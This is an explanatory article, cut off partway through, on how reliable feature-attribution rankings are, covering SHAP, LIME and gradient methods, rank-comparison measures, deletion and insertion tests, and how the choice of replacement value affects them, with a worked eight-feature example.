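# How reliable feature-attribution rankings are, from the most important inputs to the least

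## What an attribution ranking says, and three ways it can be wrong

Feature attribution is a way of explaining a machine-learning model's output by giving each input, or *feature*, a number called an *attribution score* for how much it contributed. A feature can be a column of a table (such as a loan applicant's income), a pixel or patch of an image, or a token of text (a word or part of one). People use the scores to look for mistakes in a model, to give a rejected loan applicant a reason, or to choose genes for further study.

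People mostly read attribution scores as a ranking, from the most important feature to the least. *Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings* (Goldwasser and Hooker, 2024) gives the example of a scientist whose model predicts disease risk from a genetic profile. She will follow up on the genes at the top of the list, and their exact scores hardly matter to her. But a ranking of 47 features makes 47 claims about position, which may not all be equally reliable, and the order may be meaningful only part of the way down the list.

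A *local* score describes a feature's role in one prediction, such as the model's decision to turn down a particular applicant. A *global* score describes its role across a whole dataset, and most global scores are averages of local ones. The two can disagree badly. Koenen and Wright (2024), in *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution*, give the example of a feature with a large coefficient in a linear model, which matters a great deal globally but has a local score near zero for anyone whose value is near zero. Both kinds of score describe the model, not the world. A model can often predict from only some of the informative features, as Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues (2022) note in *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain*, so a feature at the bottom of the ranking may still carry plenty of information about the outcome.

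Attribution scores usually have a sign. In a medical example from *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), sneezing and headache count toward a prediction of flu, and the absence of fatigue counts against it. Sorting by signed score would put the strongest evidence against flu last, while sorting by absolute size puts it near the top, where a doctor would want it. Rankings usually sort by absolute size, and "ranking" below means that kind unless stated otherwise.

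### How the methods produce a score

Many popular methods simulate the absence of features and record how the model's output changes. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) fits 26 methods into this framework. The methods differ in how they remove a feature, which model behavior they record, and how they turn the recorded changes into a score.

*Occlusion* is the simplest method. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, slid a gray square over an image and recorded the classifier's probability for the correct class at each position. A sharp drop in probability means the covered patch was important. The same image and square give the same scores every time.

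*Shapley values* come from game theory, where they divide a payoff among cooperating players. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, built the method called SHAP on them. Write *v*(*S*) for the model's output when it has only the features in the set *S*, with typical values standing in for the rest. The score of feature *i*, out of a full set *F*, is then

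$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

The score for feature *i* is the average change in the model's output when *i* is added, taken over every possible order of adding the features one at a time. The scores and a constant add up exactly to the model's output. The scores are hard to compute exactly because there are so many subsets of features, about 140 trillion for 47 features. A linear model with independent features has a shortcut formula, but SHAP programs generally draw subsets at random, and usually draw the stand-in values at random from background data too. Kernel SHAP, which works on any model, estimates all the scores together by fitting a weighted linear regression to the sampled outputs.

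*LIME*, the method of Ribeiro and colleagues, also relies on random draws. It switches off random subsets of words or image patches, runs the model on each altered input, and gives more weight to those closer to the original. It then fits a linear model with at most *K* features to the results and uses the coefficients as scores, so it doesn't rank the features left out of that linear model. Ribeiro and colleagues described LIME as fairly robust to sampling noise, but Goldwasser and Hooker count it among the methods whose top features can change from one run to the next.

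*Gradient methods* take the derivative of the output with respect to each feature, which measures how much a tiny change in that feature would move the output. Computing a neural network's gradient requires no random sampling, but the result is often visually noisy. In *SmoothGrad*, Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) proposed averaging the gradient over copies of the image with random noise added, which makes the result partly random. They saw little further change beyond 50 copies. *Integrated gradients*, introduced by Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, add up the gradients along a straight line from a reference input, such as a black image, to the real one, then multiply each feature's total by the change in that feature between the two inputs. This takes 20 to 300 gradient computations and no random sampling.

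### A model with eight features

A small artificial model makes it possible to see what an error in a ranking costs. Let the output be the sum of eight contributions, one from each of the features A to H:

| Feature | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contribution | 0.40 | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.02 |

The total is 1.00. Removing a feature means replacing its value with one that makes its contribution zero. Occlusion then gives the numbers in the table, since removing A lowers the output by 0.40. Shapley values give the same numbers because the features don't interact, so A adds 0.40 regardless of the order in which features are added. This model therefore has an unambiguous true ranking.

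Even in this model, ranking inputs by gradient can give a different order from ranking them by contribution. Suppose A has a value of 4 and a weight of 0.1, so it contributes 0.40, while H has a value of 0.1 and a weight of 0.2, so it contributes 0.02. Each input's gradient is its weight, so the gradient ranking puts H above A.

The eight scores are unevenly spread, as real scores typically are. A alone supplies 40% of the output and the first three features supply 75%, while the other five share the remaining quarter. This spread of scores over the features is the *importance distribution*. Smilkov and colleagues found that a few pixels had gradients so far above the average that the resulting maps could come out almost entirely black unless they capped the extreme values. Scores for tabular data often have a similar spread. *A Reliability Study of Explainable AI for Freight Mode Classification*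 (2026), which explains models that predict how a shipment will travel, describes a long tail of near-zero scores among its 47 features. Scores in such a tail are close together, so small errors can change their order. In our example, errors of 0.01 in opposite directions are enough to swap E and F, but not A and B.

### Three targets

A ranking can be wrong about three different things, and the fixes have little in common.

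A ranking can be wrong because its scores differ from the exact scores, which the method would return with unlimited computation. This is *estimation error*, and it affects any method that samples. Goldwasser and Hooker tested whether the top feature was ahead of all the others by more than sampling noise could explain. On their German Credit data, which have 1,000 rows and 20 features, the top feature failed this test at the 5% significance level for over 25% of the inputs they tried. A failure means that there were too few samples to confirm the top feature, which may still be correct. More samples reduce estimation error, because the error of an average shrinks with the square root of the number of samples.

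A ranking can also fail to reflect what the model's output depends on. This is *unfaithfulness*, and more sampling doesn't fix it. Sundararajan and colleagues give an example with one feature: f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU turns negative numbers into zero and leaves other numbers unchanged. The output rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1, then stays flat. Changing x from 0 to 2 therefore raises the output from 0 to 1, but the gradient at x = 2 is exactly 0, with no estimation error.

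Researchers often check faithfulness by deleting or inserting features in ranked order and watching how the output changes. But the faithful answer is not always clear. For example, a model might output the smaller of two numbers, min(x₁, x₂), with a reference of 0 for both features and an input of x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 3. Integrated gradients gives x₁ all the credit, because x₁ limits the output to 1. Shapley values give each feature half, because raising either one alone leaves the output at 0. Both calculations are exact, and Sundararajan and colleagues, who invented integrated gradients, call the preference between the two methods somewhat subjective.

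The choice of reference can also change a ranking. In a simulation by Koenen and Wright, one feature has a mean of 2 and enters the output directly. For a person whose value is 2, the feature's score is about 2 when the reference is zero and about 0 when the reference is the mean. Changing only the reference can therefore move the feature from near the top of that person's ranking to the bottom.

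The last target is what holds across equally good models. Training involves chance, so if two features carry similar information, one training run may rely on the first and another on the second. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, measured how often two retrained models put a pair of features in opposite orders. For one pair in a breast cancer dataset, this happened 48% of the time, close to the 50% expected if the order were random. They found instability in 68% of 77 public datasets.

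They also proved that with correlated features no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete at once. Suppose feature *j* scores above feature *k* in one good model and below it in another. A complete ranking has to put one feature above the other, and a stable ranking has to keep that order for both models, so the ranking is unfaithful to one of them. "Faithful" has a narrower meaning here than in the paragraphs above. Caraker and colleagues require only that a ranking match the scores some method gives for one model, so a ranking that matched the misleading zero gradient would still count as faithful.

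A ranking can meet one of these targets and miss another. Suppose that two of the eight features, A and B, are near copies of each other and both have a value close to 1, so that their contributions are about equal to their weights, 0.40 and 0.22. Retraining the model might swap those weights, and the predictions would hardly change because A and B move together. Each model's ranking would be exact and faithful to that model, but the two rankings would disagree about first place. Averaging over many such retrainings would give both features 0.31, which is stable and arguably the right answer for the modeling problem as a whole, but describes neither model. Anyone explaining a decision made by one particular model should want that model's own ranking, even though retraining could change it.

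### One number for two rankings

Most of the evidence on reliability comes from comparing two rankings of the same features: two runs, two models, or an estimate and the truth. Two correlation measures are standard, and *Uncertainty Gating for Cost-Aware Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives both for features ranked by absolute score. *Spearman's correlation* uses the difference *dᵢ* between the two ranks of each feature, with *n* features in all:

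$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

*Kendall's correlation* takes the number of feature pairs in the same order in both rankings, subtracts the number in opposite orders, and divides by the total number of pairs. Like Spearman's correlation, it equals 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones. *Top-k Jaccard overlap* compares only the top *k* features of each ranking. It divides the number of features that the two top-*k* sets share by the number that appear in at least one of them, so it runs from 0 to 1. *A Human-Centric Approach to Explainable AI for Personalized Education* (2025), for example, reports Spearman's correlation and the Jaccard overlap of the ten most important features.

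Here is what these measures give when the true order of the eight features, ABCDEFGH, gets damaged in four ways:

| Damaged ranking | Spearman | Kendall | Top-2 Jaccard | First place | True contribution of the top two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BACDEFGH | 0.98 | 0.93 | 1 | B | 0.62 |
| ABCDEFHG | 0.98 | 0.93 | 1 | A | 0.62 |
| DCBAEFGH | 0.76 | 0.57 | 0 | D | 0.21 |
| ABCDHGFE | 0.76 | 0.57 | 1 | A | 0.62 |

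Neither correlation distinguishes a mistake at the top from the same mistake at the bottom. *Are Your Explanations Reliable?* (2023) illustrates this with the alphabet, where swapping *a* and *b* lowers both correlations exactly as much as swapping *y* and *z*. In the eight-feature model, reversing the last four features only reorders contributions of 0.06 or less. Reversing the first four puts a feature worth 0.08 in first place and drops the one worth 0.40 to fourth. Spearman's correlation is 0.76 in both cases. Jaccard overlap does distinguish them, but it gives a perfect 1 to the ranking that has A and B the wrong way round.

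The longer the list, the less a given change among the top features lowers Spearman's correlation. Suppose the top five of 47 features trade places with the next five, so that each of the ten moves by five ranks. The new top five contains none of the true top five, but Spearman's correlation between the two rankings is still 0.986.

Something like this happened with real models in *A Reliability Study of Explainable AI for Freight Mode Classification*. The correlations between different models over all 47 ranks were high, from 0.83 to 0.98, because most of the features barely mattered in any model. But the mean Jaccard overlap of the models' top-five sets was only 0.44, roughly what two lists get by sharing three features out of five, and the two models with the least overlap shared only one.

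In the same study, the correlation also understated how stable some models' top features were. When each model was compared with retrained copies of itself, the linear model had the highest full-ranking correlation, 0.917. Two kinds of tree ensemble had correlations of only 0.76 to 0.79, because their near-zero features often swapped ranks. Yet those tree ensembles had the most stable top-five sets, with overlaps of 0.80 and 0.76, compared with 0.38 for a basic neural network. Choosing a model by Spearman's correlation would have penalized the tree ensembles for noise in features that hardly matter.

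Comparing the scores instead of the ranks doesn't solve the problem. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) compared repeated Kernel SHAP runs on the same inputs and counted how often two runs differed by more than a randomized baseline. That share rounded to 0% when measured by the ordinary distance between the two lists of scores, but reached 49% on one credit dataset when measured by the overlap of the top three features. Part of this disagreement may be harmless, since two nearly tied features can swap third and fourth place without changing the top feature.

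One fix is to give mistakes near the top more weight, for instance by weighting rank *r* by 1/*r*. *Detect influential points of feature rankings* (2023) objects that fixed weights treat stable and unstable rankings alike, and fits the weights to the data instead. *Are machine learning interpretations reliable?* (2025) drops the lower ranks and uses three top-*K* measures, at least one of which also accounts for order. A simpler option is to choose the features that matter before comparing the rankings. Krishna and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, let the user pick a set of features and calculate the share of pairs in it that two explanations put in the same order. With A and B swapped, that share is 0 for the set {A, B} and 1 for the other six features, which shows that the error is in the order of A and B.

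## How deletion and insertion tests score a ranking

A deletion test replaces an input's features one after another, starting with the highest-ranked, and records how the model's output changes. If the model depends most on the top-ranked features, the output should fall fast. An insertion test starts with every feature replaced and restores them in the same order, so a good ranking makes the output rise fast.

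Gevaert and colleagues trace the deletion test to Wojciech Samek and colleagues, who in 2015 replaced the highest-ranked pixels of an image with random noise and measured how much the output dropped. Vitali Petsiuk, Abir Das and Kate Saenko introduced the now common form of the two tests in 2018, in the paper that presented the attribution method RISE.

### The procedure

Suppose an attribution method has ranked the *n* features of one input. The deletion test then runs as follows:

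1. Run the model on the intact input and pick the output to follow, usually the probability of the class the model predicts.
2. Set the highest-ranked feature to the replacement value, such as black for a pixel or a mask token for a word, and run the model again.
3. Replace the next feature too, leaving the earlier ones replaced, and continue until no original feature remains.
4. Average the recorded outputs.

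Write *T*ₖ for the top-*k* set and, as in the Shapley formula, *v*(*S*) for the output when the model has only the features in *S*. Schinagl, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues (2026), in *Learn to Rank*, define the areas under the two curves in a way that amounts to

$$\text{AUC}_{\text{del}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} v(F \setminus T_k) \qquad\qquad \text{AUC}_{\text{ins}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} v(T_k)$$

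A ranking scores well if it has a low deletion area and a high insertion area. The formulas use the order of the features but not the size of their attribution scores, so multiplying every score by ten changes neither area.

A 224-by-224 image has 50,176 pixels, and most studies replace many at a time to save computation. Some also stop early. Gevaert and colleagues deleted at most 15% of the pixels, because the more pixels are deleted, the less the image resembles the model's training data. The result also depends on the replacement value, which the next section covers.

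### What a mistake costs

In the eight-feature model, deleting the features in the correct order gives outputs of 1.00, 0.60, 0.38, 0.25, 0.17, 0.11, 0.06, 0.02 and 0, which sum to 2.59. (The formula above leaves out the starting 1.00 and divides by 8, which gives 0.20. The sum is easier to work with, and it puts competing rankings in the same order.)

There is a shortcut to this sum. The feature in first place is present in only one of the recorded outputs, the starting one. The feature in second place is present in two, and so on. Each contribution therefore enters the sum as many times as its position in the ranking:

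$$\sum_{k=0}^{n} v(F \setminus T_k) = \sum_{r=1}^{n} r\,c_{(r)}$$

Here *c*₍ᵣ₎ is the contribution of the feature in place *r*. Swapping two neighbouring features moves the one with the larger contribution back a place and the other forward a place, so it worsens the score by exactly the difference between their contributions. Swapping two features three places apart worsens the score by three times the difference.

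| Ranking | Deletion sum | Cost of the mistakes | Spearman |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABCDEFGH (correct) | 2.59 | 0 | 1 |
| ABCDEFHG | 2.61 | 0.02 | 0.98 |
| ABCDHGFE | 2.72 | 0.13 | 0.76 |
| BACDEFGH | 2.77 | 0.18 | 0.98 |
| DCBAEFGH | 3.64 | 1.05 | 0.76 |
| Random order, on average | 4.50 | 1.91 | 0 |
| HGFEDCBA | 6.41 | 3.82 | −1 |

A mistake at the top of the ranking worsens the deletion sum more than the same mistake at the bottom, whereas Spearman's correlation treats the two equally. Reversing the first four features worsens the sum eight times as much as reversing the last four.

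But the sum depends little on the order of the bottom four features. Reversing them worsens it by 0.13, less than the 0.18 from swapping A and B. Putting them in random order worsens it by only 0.065 on average, about 3% of the difference between the correct ranking and a random one. That small penalty may be fair when grading the ranking as a whole, since the output barely depends on those features, but it means a good deletion score is no evidence that they are in the right order.

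### Deleting from the bottom

The same test can run in the opposite direction, replacing the lowest-ranked feature first. A good ranking then keeps the output high for as long as possible. Gevaert and colleagues call the two directions *most-relevant-first* and *least-relevant-first*.

In the eight-feature model, deleting the least relevant features first adds no information, even about the tail of the ranking. The feature in place *r* is deleted in step 9 − *r*, so the new sum is always 9 minus the old one, and every ranking mistake carries the same penalty as before. Insertion adds no information either, because with the same replacement value, restoring the top *k* features produces the same input as deleting all the others. The insertion curve is therefore the least-relevant-first deletion curve in reverse.

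Gevaert and colleagues found much the same thing in real models, which aren't additive. They ran both directions on 14 attribution methods and eight image datasets, saw strong negative correlations between the two scores, and concluded that running one direction is mostly enough.

Deleting in the second direction is worth the extra computation when the output drops to 0 early. Suppose the eight-feature model outputs 0 whenever the remaining contributions add up to less than 0.30. Deleting from the top now gives 1.00, 0.60, 0.38 and then only zeros. The sum is 1.98 for every order of the last five features, so the test has checked only the top three places out of eight. Deleting from the bottom removes H, G, F, E, D and C while the output is still 0.40 or more, and reversing the bottom four features changes the sum for this direction by the full 0.13.

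For this reason, Gevaert and colleagues classify one test as a test of only the top of the ranking, even though it deletes every segment of an image. Once the important segments are gone and the output is low, deleting the rest hardly affects the score. Long texts have a related problem. *Normalized AOPC* (Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues, 2025) suggests that models use only a few of the words in a long text, so most deletions change nothing but still count toward the average.

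### The versions for text

Researchers who work on text usually report *comprehensiveness* and *sufficiency*, which Jay DeYoung and colleagues defined in 2020 for a benchmark called ERASER. Comprehensiveness is the drop in the output when the top-ranked tokens are gone. Sufficiency is the drop when only those tokens remain:

$$\text{comp}_k = v(F) - v(F \setminus T_k) \qquad\qquad \text{suff}_k = v(F) - v(T_k)$$

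A good ranking has high comprehensiveness and low sufficiency. Some papers reverse sufficiency so that higher is better, so it helps to check the direction before reading a table. Edin and colleagues average the drop over every step, and compute sufficiency by deleting features from the bottom of the ranking up. By these definitions, the correct ranking of the eight features has a comprehensiveness of 0.80 and a sufficiency of 0.32.

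When a test uses a single *k*, the order inside the top-*k* set doesn't affect the score. Zhao and Aletras (2023), in *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics*, illustrate this with two methods that both choose "like" and "movie" as the top two words of a review, but in opposite orders. Both methods get the same comprehensiveness and sufficiency scores. Averaging over several values of *k* only partly fixes this. Zhao and Aletras, following common practice, used the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens. In a text of 100 tokens, the average still doesn't depend on the order within places 2 to 5, 6 to 10, 11 to 20, 21 to 50, or 51 to 100.

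*Top-k drop*, a measure from work on language models, is comprehensiveness at one value of *k*, computed on the logarithm of the probability.

### Inputs that duplicate or need each other

Suppose the output is the larger of two features, max(x₁, x₂), and both equal 1. Setting either one to 0 leaves the output at 1, because the other is still 1. Occlusion would therefore score both features at zero, although together they determine the output. The output falls to 0 only when both are deleted, so the deletion curve is 1, 1, 0 in either order.

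Edin and colleagues use a slightly larger model of this kind. Its output gets 0.7 if x₁ or x₂ is present and another 0.3 if x₃ or x₄ is present. Deletion and insertion now favor different rankings. The output falls fastest if x₁ and x₂ are removed first, so deletion favors x₁, x₂, x₃, x₄. It rises fastest if one feature from each pair is restored first, so insertion favors x₁, x₃, x₂, x₄. No ranking can start with both the pair whose removal lowers the output most and a pair that is enough to produce the full output.

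Interactions also change the highest possible score. The best possible comprehensiveness is 0.60 for this "or" model and 0.925 for an "and" model, in which a pair counts only when it is complete. The maximum differs even between linear models. Edin and colleagues compare one with contributions of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 to one with 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 and 0. Perfect attributions score 0.75 on the first and 0.90 on the second because the second relies on fewer features.

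The same happened with real language models. On 339 very short Yelp reviews, the best possible comprehensiveness was around 0.3 for one model and 0.8 for another, so a score of 0.25 would be excellent on the first and poor on the second. Edin and colleagues found eleven studies at leading venues that had compared such scores across models. Their remedy is to rescale each score by the lowest and highest values that any order could reach on that input:

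$$\text{normalized score} = \frac{\text{score} - \text{lowest}}{\text{highest} - \text{lowest}}$$

Finding the two limits exactly requires trying all *n*! token orders, so for longer texts an approximate search extends a handful of the best partial orders one token at a time. Rescaling often changed which models seemed to have the most faithful explanations. On one dataset, the Kendall correlation between the model rankings before and after rescaling was as low as 0.25. The ranking of attribution methods within one model hardly changed, with correlations of 0.81 to 0.99. Raw scores are therefore reasonably safe for comparing methods on one model but unsafe for comparing models.

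### The random-order control

A deletion score needs a baseline, usually the score of a random ranking. In the eight-feature model, random rankings average 4.50, so a method that scored 4.3 would be barely better than random, even if its curve looked steep.

Gevaert and colleagues tested whether each method did significantly better than random pixel scores, using 256 images per dataset. On the two datasets with the smallest images, most methods beat the random scores on nearly every test. On larger images, the results varied by method and test.

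Zhao and Aletras compared real and random attributions on each text, using five attribution methods and four text datasets. The real attribution scored strictly better only 39% of the time on comprehensiveness and 35% on sufficiency, so the score of a single text is weak evidence about the ranking of that text. Percentages below 50% don't mean that random rankings are better, because ties count as failures, and the formulas make ties likely by setting negative drops to zero.

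Zhao and Aletras proposed a softer deletion, which blanks out a random part of each token's internal vector in proportion to the token's attribution score. This raised the two figures to 53% and 46%. But under soft deletion, methods with larger average scores keep more of the text and so look more sufficient. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (Huang and Chan, 2026) showed this by using random scores as a control. On movie reviews, the random scores kept 80 words on average, while most real methods kept about 20, and the random scores beat all but one of the real methods on soft sufficiency. When Huang and Chan made every method keep the same expected share of the text, the random scores fell to last place on sufficiency. On comprehensiveness, they still beat three of the eight real methods with one of the paper's two main models.

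### Random ablations

Another kind of test deletes many random sets of features instead of following the ranking. It adds up the attribution scores in each set, then correlates these sums with the resulting changes in the output. Gevaert and colleagues use a version called *Sensitivity-n*, in which every set has *n* features, and classify it as a test of the whole ranking rather than just one end.

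Deleting random sets of inputs can distinguish some attributions that ordered deletion cannot. When we delete each of the two duplicate inputs from the earlier example with probability one half, the summed scores have a correlation of 0.82 with the output if the attribution scores the duplicates equally, and 0.58 if it gives one of them all the credit. The ordered deletion curve was the same whichever duplicate came first.

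The tail is another matter. In the eight-feature model, with each feature deleted independently with probability one half, the ordinary correlation works out to

$$\frac{\sum_i c_i s_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i c_i^2 \, \sum_i s_i^2}}$$

where *cᵢ* is the true contribution and *sᵢ* the attribution score. If A and B trade scores, the correlation drops from 1 to 0.86. If the bottom four scores are in reverse order, it drops only to 0.99. A swap now costs an amount proportional to the *square* of the gap, so the mistake at the top costs 19 times as much as the one at the bottom. In the deletion test it cost 1.4 times as much. Random ablation involves every feature, but on this model it is even less informative about the order of the small ones.

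It is also noisy when there are many features, because 100 random sets of pixels are a tiny sample of the possible sets. Gevaert and colleagues got a much clearer signal on large images by deleting whole segments.

### Three studies of language models

*Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) uses both kinds of test. It estimates which parts of a supplied text a language model relied on for its answer, scoring either single tokens or whole sentences. Its method, AT2, starts from attention weights, which determine how much a model draws on each earlier token. A model has hundreds of *attention heads*, each with its own weights, and AT2 learns how much to count each head by predicting the effects of random ablations. Training used 2,000 examples with 32 ablations each, after which AT2 can score a new answer without any ablations.

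Cohen-Wang and colleagues evaluated AT2 on 400 examples from each of several datasets, including news summaries and question answering. They measured the top-5 drop and the rank correlation over random ablations. On both measures, AT2 beat gradients and a plain average of the attention weights, and roughly matched a much slower method that runs many ablations for every new example. The top-5 drop is the more independent check, because AT2 is trained to predict the effects of random ablations. But it covers only five sources and doesn't depend on their order.

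AT2's rankings also have a practical use. In a task where two passages hold the answer and the rest are distractors, the model answered better when it saw only the passages that AT2 ranked highest. This requires the ranking to separate the useful passages from the others, but the order within each group doesn't matter.

Huang and Chan ran ordinary deletion and insertion on two *decoder-only* models (models that write text one token at a time), Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. They used two sets of reviews and a set of yes-or-no questions, and replaced 5% of the tokens at each step. They recorded how often the predicted class flipped instead of the probability, so in their results a good ranking has a *high* deletion area and a *low* insertion area.

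The two tests sometimes disagreed about whether a method worked. On movie reviews with Llama, integrated gradients had a deletion area of 0.169, slightly worse than the 0.177 of a random order, but an insertion area of 0.128, far better than random's 0.172. Its top tokens were apparently enough to support the prediction, but other evidence in the review took their place when they were removed. One would expect this pattern from redundant inputs, and movie reviews tend to be repetitive.

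Huang and Chan's own method, Grad-ELLM, combines gradients with attention. By default it "loosens" the attention weights, which spreads the scores over more tokens. It did less well on these tests than on their soft ones, and they blame the denser scores: when many scores are close together, a little noise is enough to reorder them. They didn't test this by adding noise, but they did run the method without loosening, which offers a partial check:

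| Model | Ranking | Deletion area (higher is better) | Insertion area (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | Grad-ELLM, loosened | 0.269 | 0.175 |
| Llama | Grad-ELLM, not loosened | 0.284 | 0.158 |
| Llama | Random order | 0.231 | 0.213 |
| Mistral | Grad-ELLM, loosened | 0.271 | 0.174 |
| Mistral | Grad-ELLM, not loosened | 0.270 | 0.176 |
| Mistral | Random order | 0.238 | 0.224 |

The denser scores did worse on both tests with Llama, as the explanation predicts, but the difference was negligible with Mistral. The explanation is plausible, but only the Llama results support it.

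A third study shows that results can depend heavily on which features are ranked together. *Tracing the Evidence* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) ranked the image patches and words that a vision-language model, Qwen3-VL-8B, used to answer visual puzzles and math problems. It reports that existing methods tend to rank words, and even punctuation and the letters of the answer options, above the relevant parts of the image. Its own method, VTRACE, follows influence through the model's intermediate reasoning and then multiplies all image scores by a common factor. It sets this factor by measuring the effect of blanking out the whole image or the whole text.

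With words and image patches ranked in one list, VTRACE's average insertion area over six benchmarks was 7.1% higher than that of the best of seven other methods, and its deletion area was 18.0% lower. The common factor can't change the order of the patches among themselves, and removing it left the image-only scores unchanged. In the joint list, including it lowered the deletion area from 0.200 to 0.187. Most of the gain came from following the reasoning. Without that step, the joint insertion area fell from 0.610 to 0.470.

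### Methods that optimize the curves

If a low deletion area and a high insertion area define a good ranking, a method could search directly for the ranking with the best areas. But sorting provides no gradient for training a neural network, because a small change in a score either leaves the order unchanged or swaps two features. Two methods from 2026 get around this problem in different ways.

Schinagl and colleagues replace the sort with a soft version, which gives each image region a set of weights over all positions instead of one definite position. The sum of a region's weights over the first *k* positions measures how far it belongs to the top-*k* set. The deletion test then fades regions out partially, which makes the whole calculation differentiable. They use this method to train a network that produces a ranking in one pass. Training uses regions of varying size, partly to save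 computation and partly to keep the network from exploiting pixel-level shortcuts.

Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026), in *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*, note that the insertion area is an average over all values of *k*. Their method, Ra-NEM, therefore draws a random *k* at each training step, keeps the top *k* pixels, and rewards the scoring network if the classifier still recognizes the image. Random noise in the scores makes the network try different orders. They trained on 10,000 images and tested on 1,000 others, with four image classifiers, and scored each method by its insertion area minus its deletion area. Ra-NEM averaged 0.494, against 0.422 for RISE and 0.374 for integrated gradients. Although it was trained for this score, Ra-NEM came first on only three of the classifiers and was fifth on the other, 0.139 behind RISE.

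Møller and colleagues also measured how much of an image they had to blank out, starting from the top of the ranking, before the classifier changed its prediction. For one classifier, the share was 17% with Ra-NEM and 24% with RISE. For another, it was 21% with Ra-NEM and 44% with RISE. Ra-NEM's lower shares support the claim that it finds the important regions, but this is still a deletion test, which is close to what Ra-NEM trains on.

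Even the ranking with the best curve may not give the best top-*k* set for every *k*. Møller and colleagues point out that a single ranking can do this only if each best set contains the one before it. Suppose a model's output rises by 0.7 when x₁ and x₂ are both present, and by 0.3 when x₃ is present. The best single feature is x₃, but the best pair is x₁ and x₂. The insertion area favors the order x₁, x₂, x₃, even though x₁ adds nothing alone. Møller and colleagues accept that the best sets for real models probably aren't nested in this way, but reply that any method that reports a single ranking has the same problem.

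Training a network to optimize the curve doesn't fix the test's weakness at the bottom of the ranking either. If contributions are additive, the reward for correctly ordering two features with adjacent ranks is the difference between their contributions, divided by the number of features. Near the bottom of a long list, that reward is close to zero, so training does very little to get their order right.

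## How the replacement value changes a deletion or insertion score

A classifier requires a value for every pixel, so a deletion test must replace the pixels it deletes. Gevaert and colleagues consider three common replacements. Replacing a pixel with the dataset's average color hardly changes it if its color was already close to average. Random values destroy more of the information, but they fill the image with grainy contrasts that photographs don't have. Blurring adds less grain but may leave an object's outline visible.

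The grain matters because the training images contained nothing like it, so the model's response could be arbitrary. The output may drop because the test removed evidence the model was using, or only because the altered image is unlike the training images. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) included random deletion as a control and concluded that both effects lower the output.

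The choice of replacement can decide which attribution method wins. Wickstrøm, Höhne and Hedström (2024), in *From Flexibility to Manipulation*, scored three methods on MNIST, a set of small images of handwritten digits. Lower scores are better:

| Method | Replacing with random noise | Replacing with blur |
|---|---|---|
| Saliency (size of the gradient) | 20.23 | 22.96 |
| Kernel SHAP | 23.94 | 24.87 |
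| LRP (passes the output back through the network layer by layer) | 25.19 | 19.31 |

LRP went from last place to first. Researchers disagree on whether black is a sensible replacement for these black-background images. Gevaert and colleagues suggest it as an intuitive choice for MNIST, since a blackened pen stroke looks like empty background. Wickstrøm and colleagues warn against it for any image with a black background, because blackening a black pixel changes nothing. Both have a point. The gap on the left side of a 3 is part of what distinguishes it from an 8, and a test that replaces pixels with black can never delete that gap.

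### Two features are enough

Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024) showed in *Back to the Baseline* that the best attribution method depends on the replacement even for a linear model, which responds to unusual inputs in a perfectly predictable way, so strange images aren't the only cause. For example, in the eight-feature model, A has a value of 4 and a weight of 0.1, and H has a value of 0.1 and a weight of 0.2, so the plain gradient puts H first. *Gradient times input* multiplies each weight by the feature's value, which gives contributions of 0.40 for A and 0.02 for H and puts A first.

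Suppose first that deleting a feature means setting it to zero. Deleting A and then H takes the output from 0.42 to 0.02 to 0, while the other order takes it from 0.42 to 0.40 to 0. Gradient times input, which ranks A first, therefore gets a much better deletion score.

Now suppose deletion instead lowers a feature by a random amount that averages 0.5, so the feature's original value no longer matters. Deleting A reduces the output by 0.05 on average, and deleting H reduces it by 0.10. The average outputs are 0.42, 0.32 and 0.27 if H is deleted first, and 0.42, 0.37 and 0.27 if A is deleted first. The plain gradient gets the better deletion score because it ranks H first.

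(Picard and colleagues state this second result for noise between 0 and 1 that is *added* to the feature. With positive weights, that noise raises the output, so a low deletion area would actually reward the reverse of the gradient order. Their conclusion holds if the noise lowers the output, as here, or if the test counts the size of the change.)

Both results follow from one expression. Replacing the value *xᵢ* with *rᵢ* lowers a linear model's output by

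$$w_i\,(x_i - r_i)$$

and the best deletion order sorts the features by this quantity. With *rᵢ* = 0 it is gradient times input. If the replacement lowers every feature by the same amount, only the weight matters. If *rᵢ* is the average value, the best order depends on how far each feature is from average. Each replacement value therefore corresponds to a different question about the model, and the winner is the attribution method that answers that question.

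### Eleven ways to delete a pixel

Picard and colleagues then ran the tests on ResNet50, an image classifier trained on ImageNet photographs. They compared over 15 attribution methods using 11 replacement schemes and 14,000 explanations. The schemes included random noise, black, the average and median colors, shuffled pixels, and scrambled versions of the image's frequency components.

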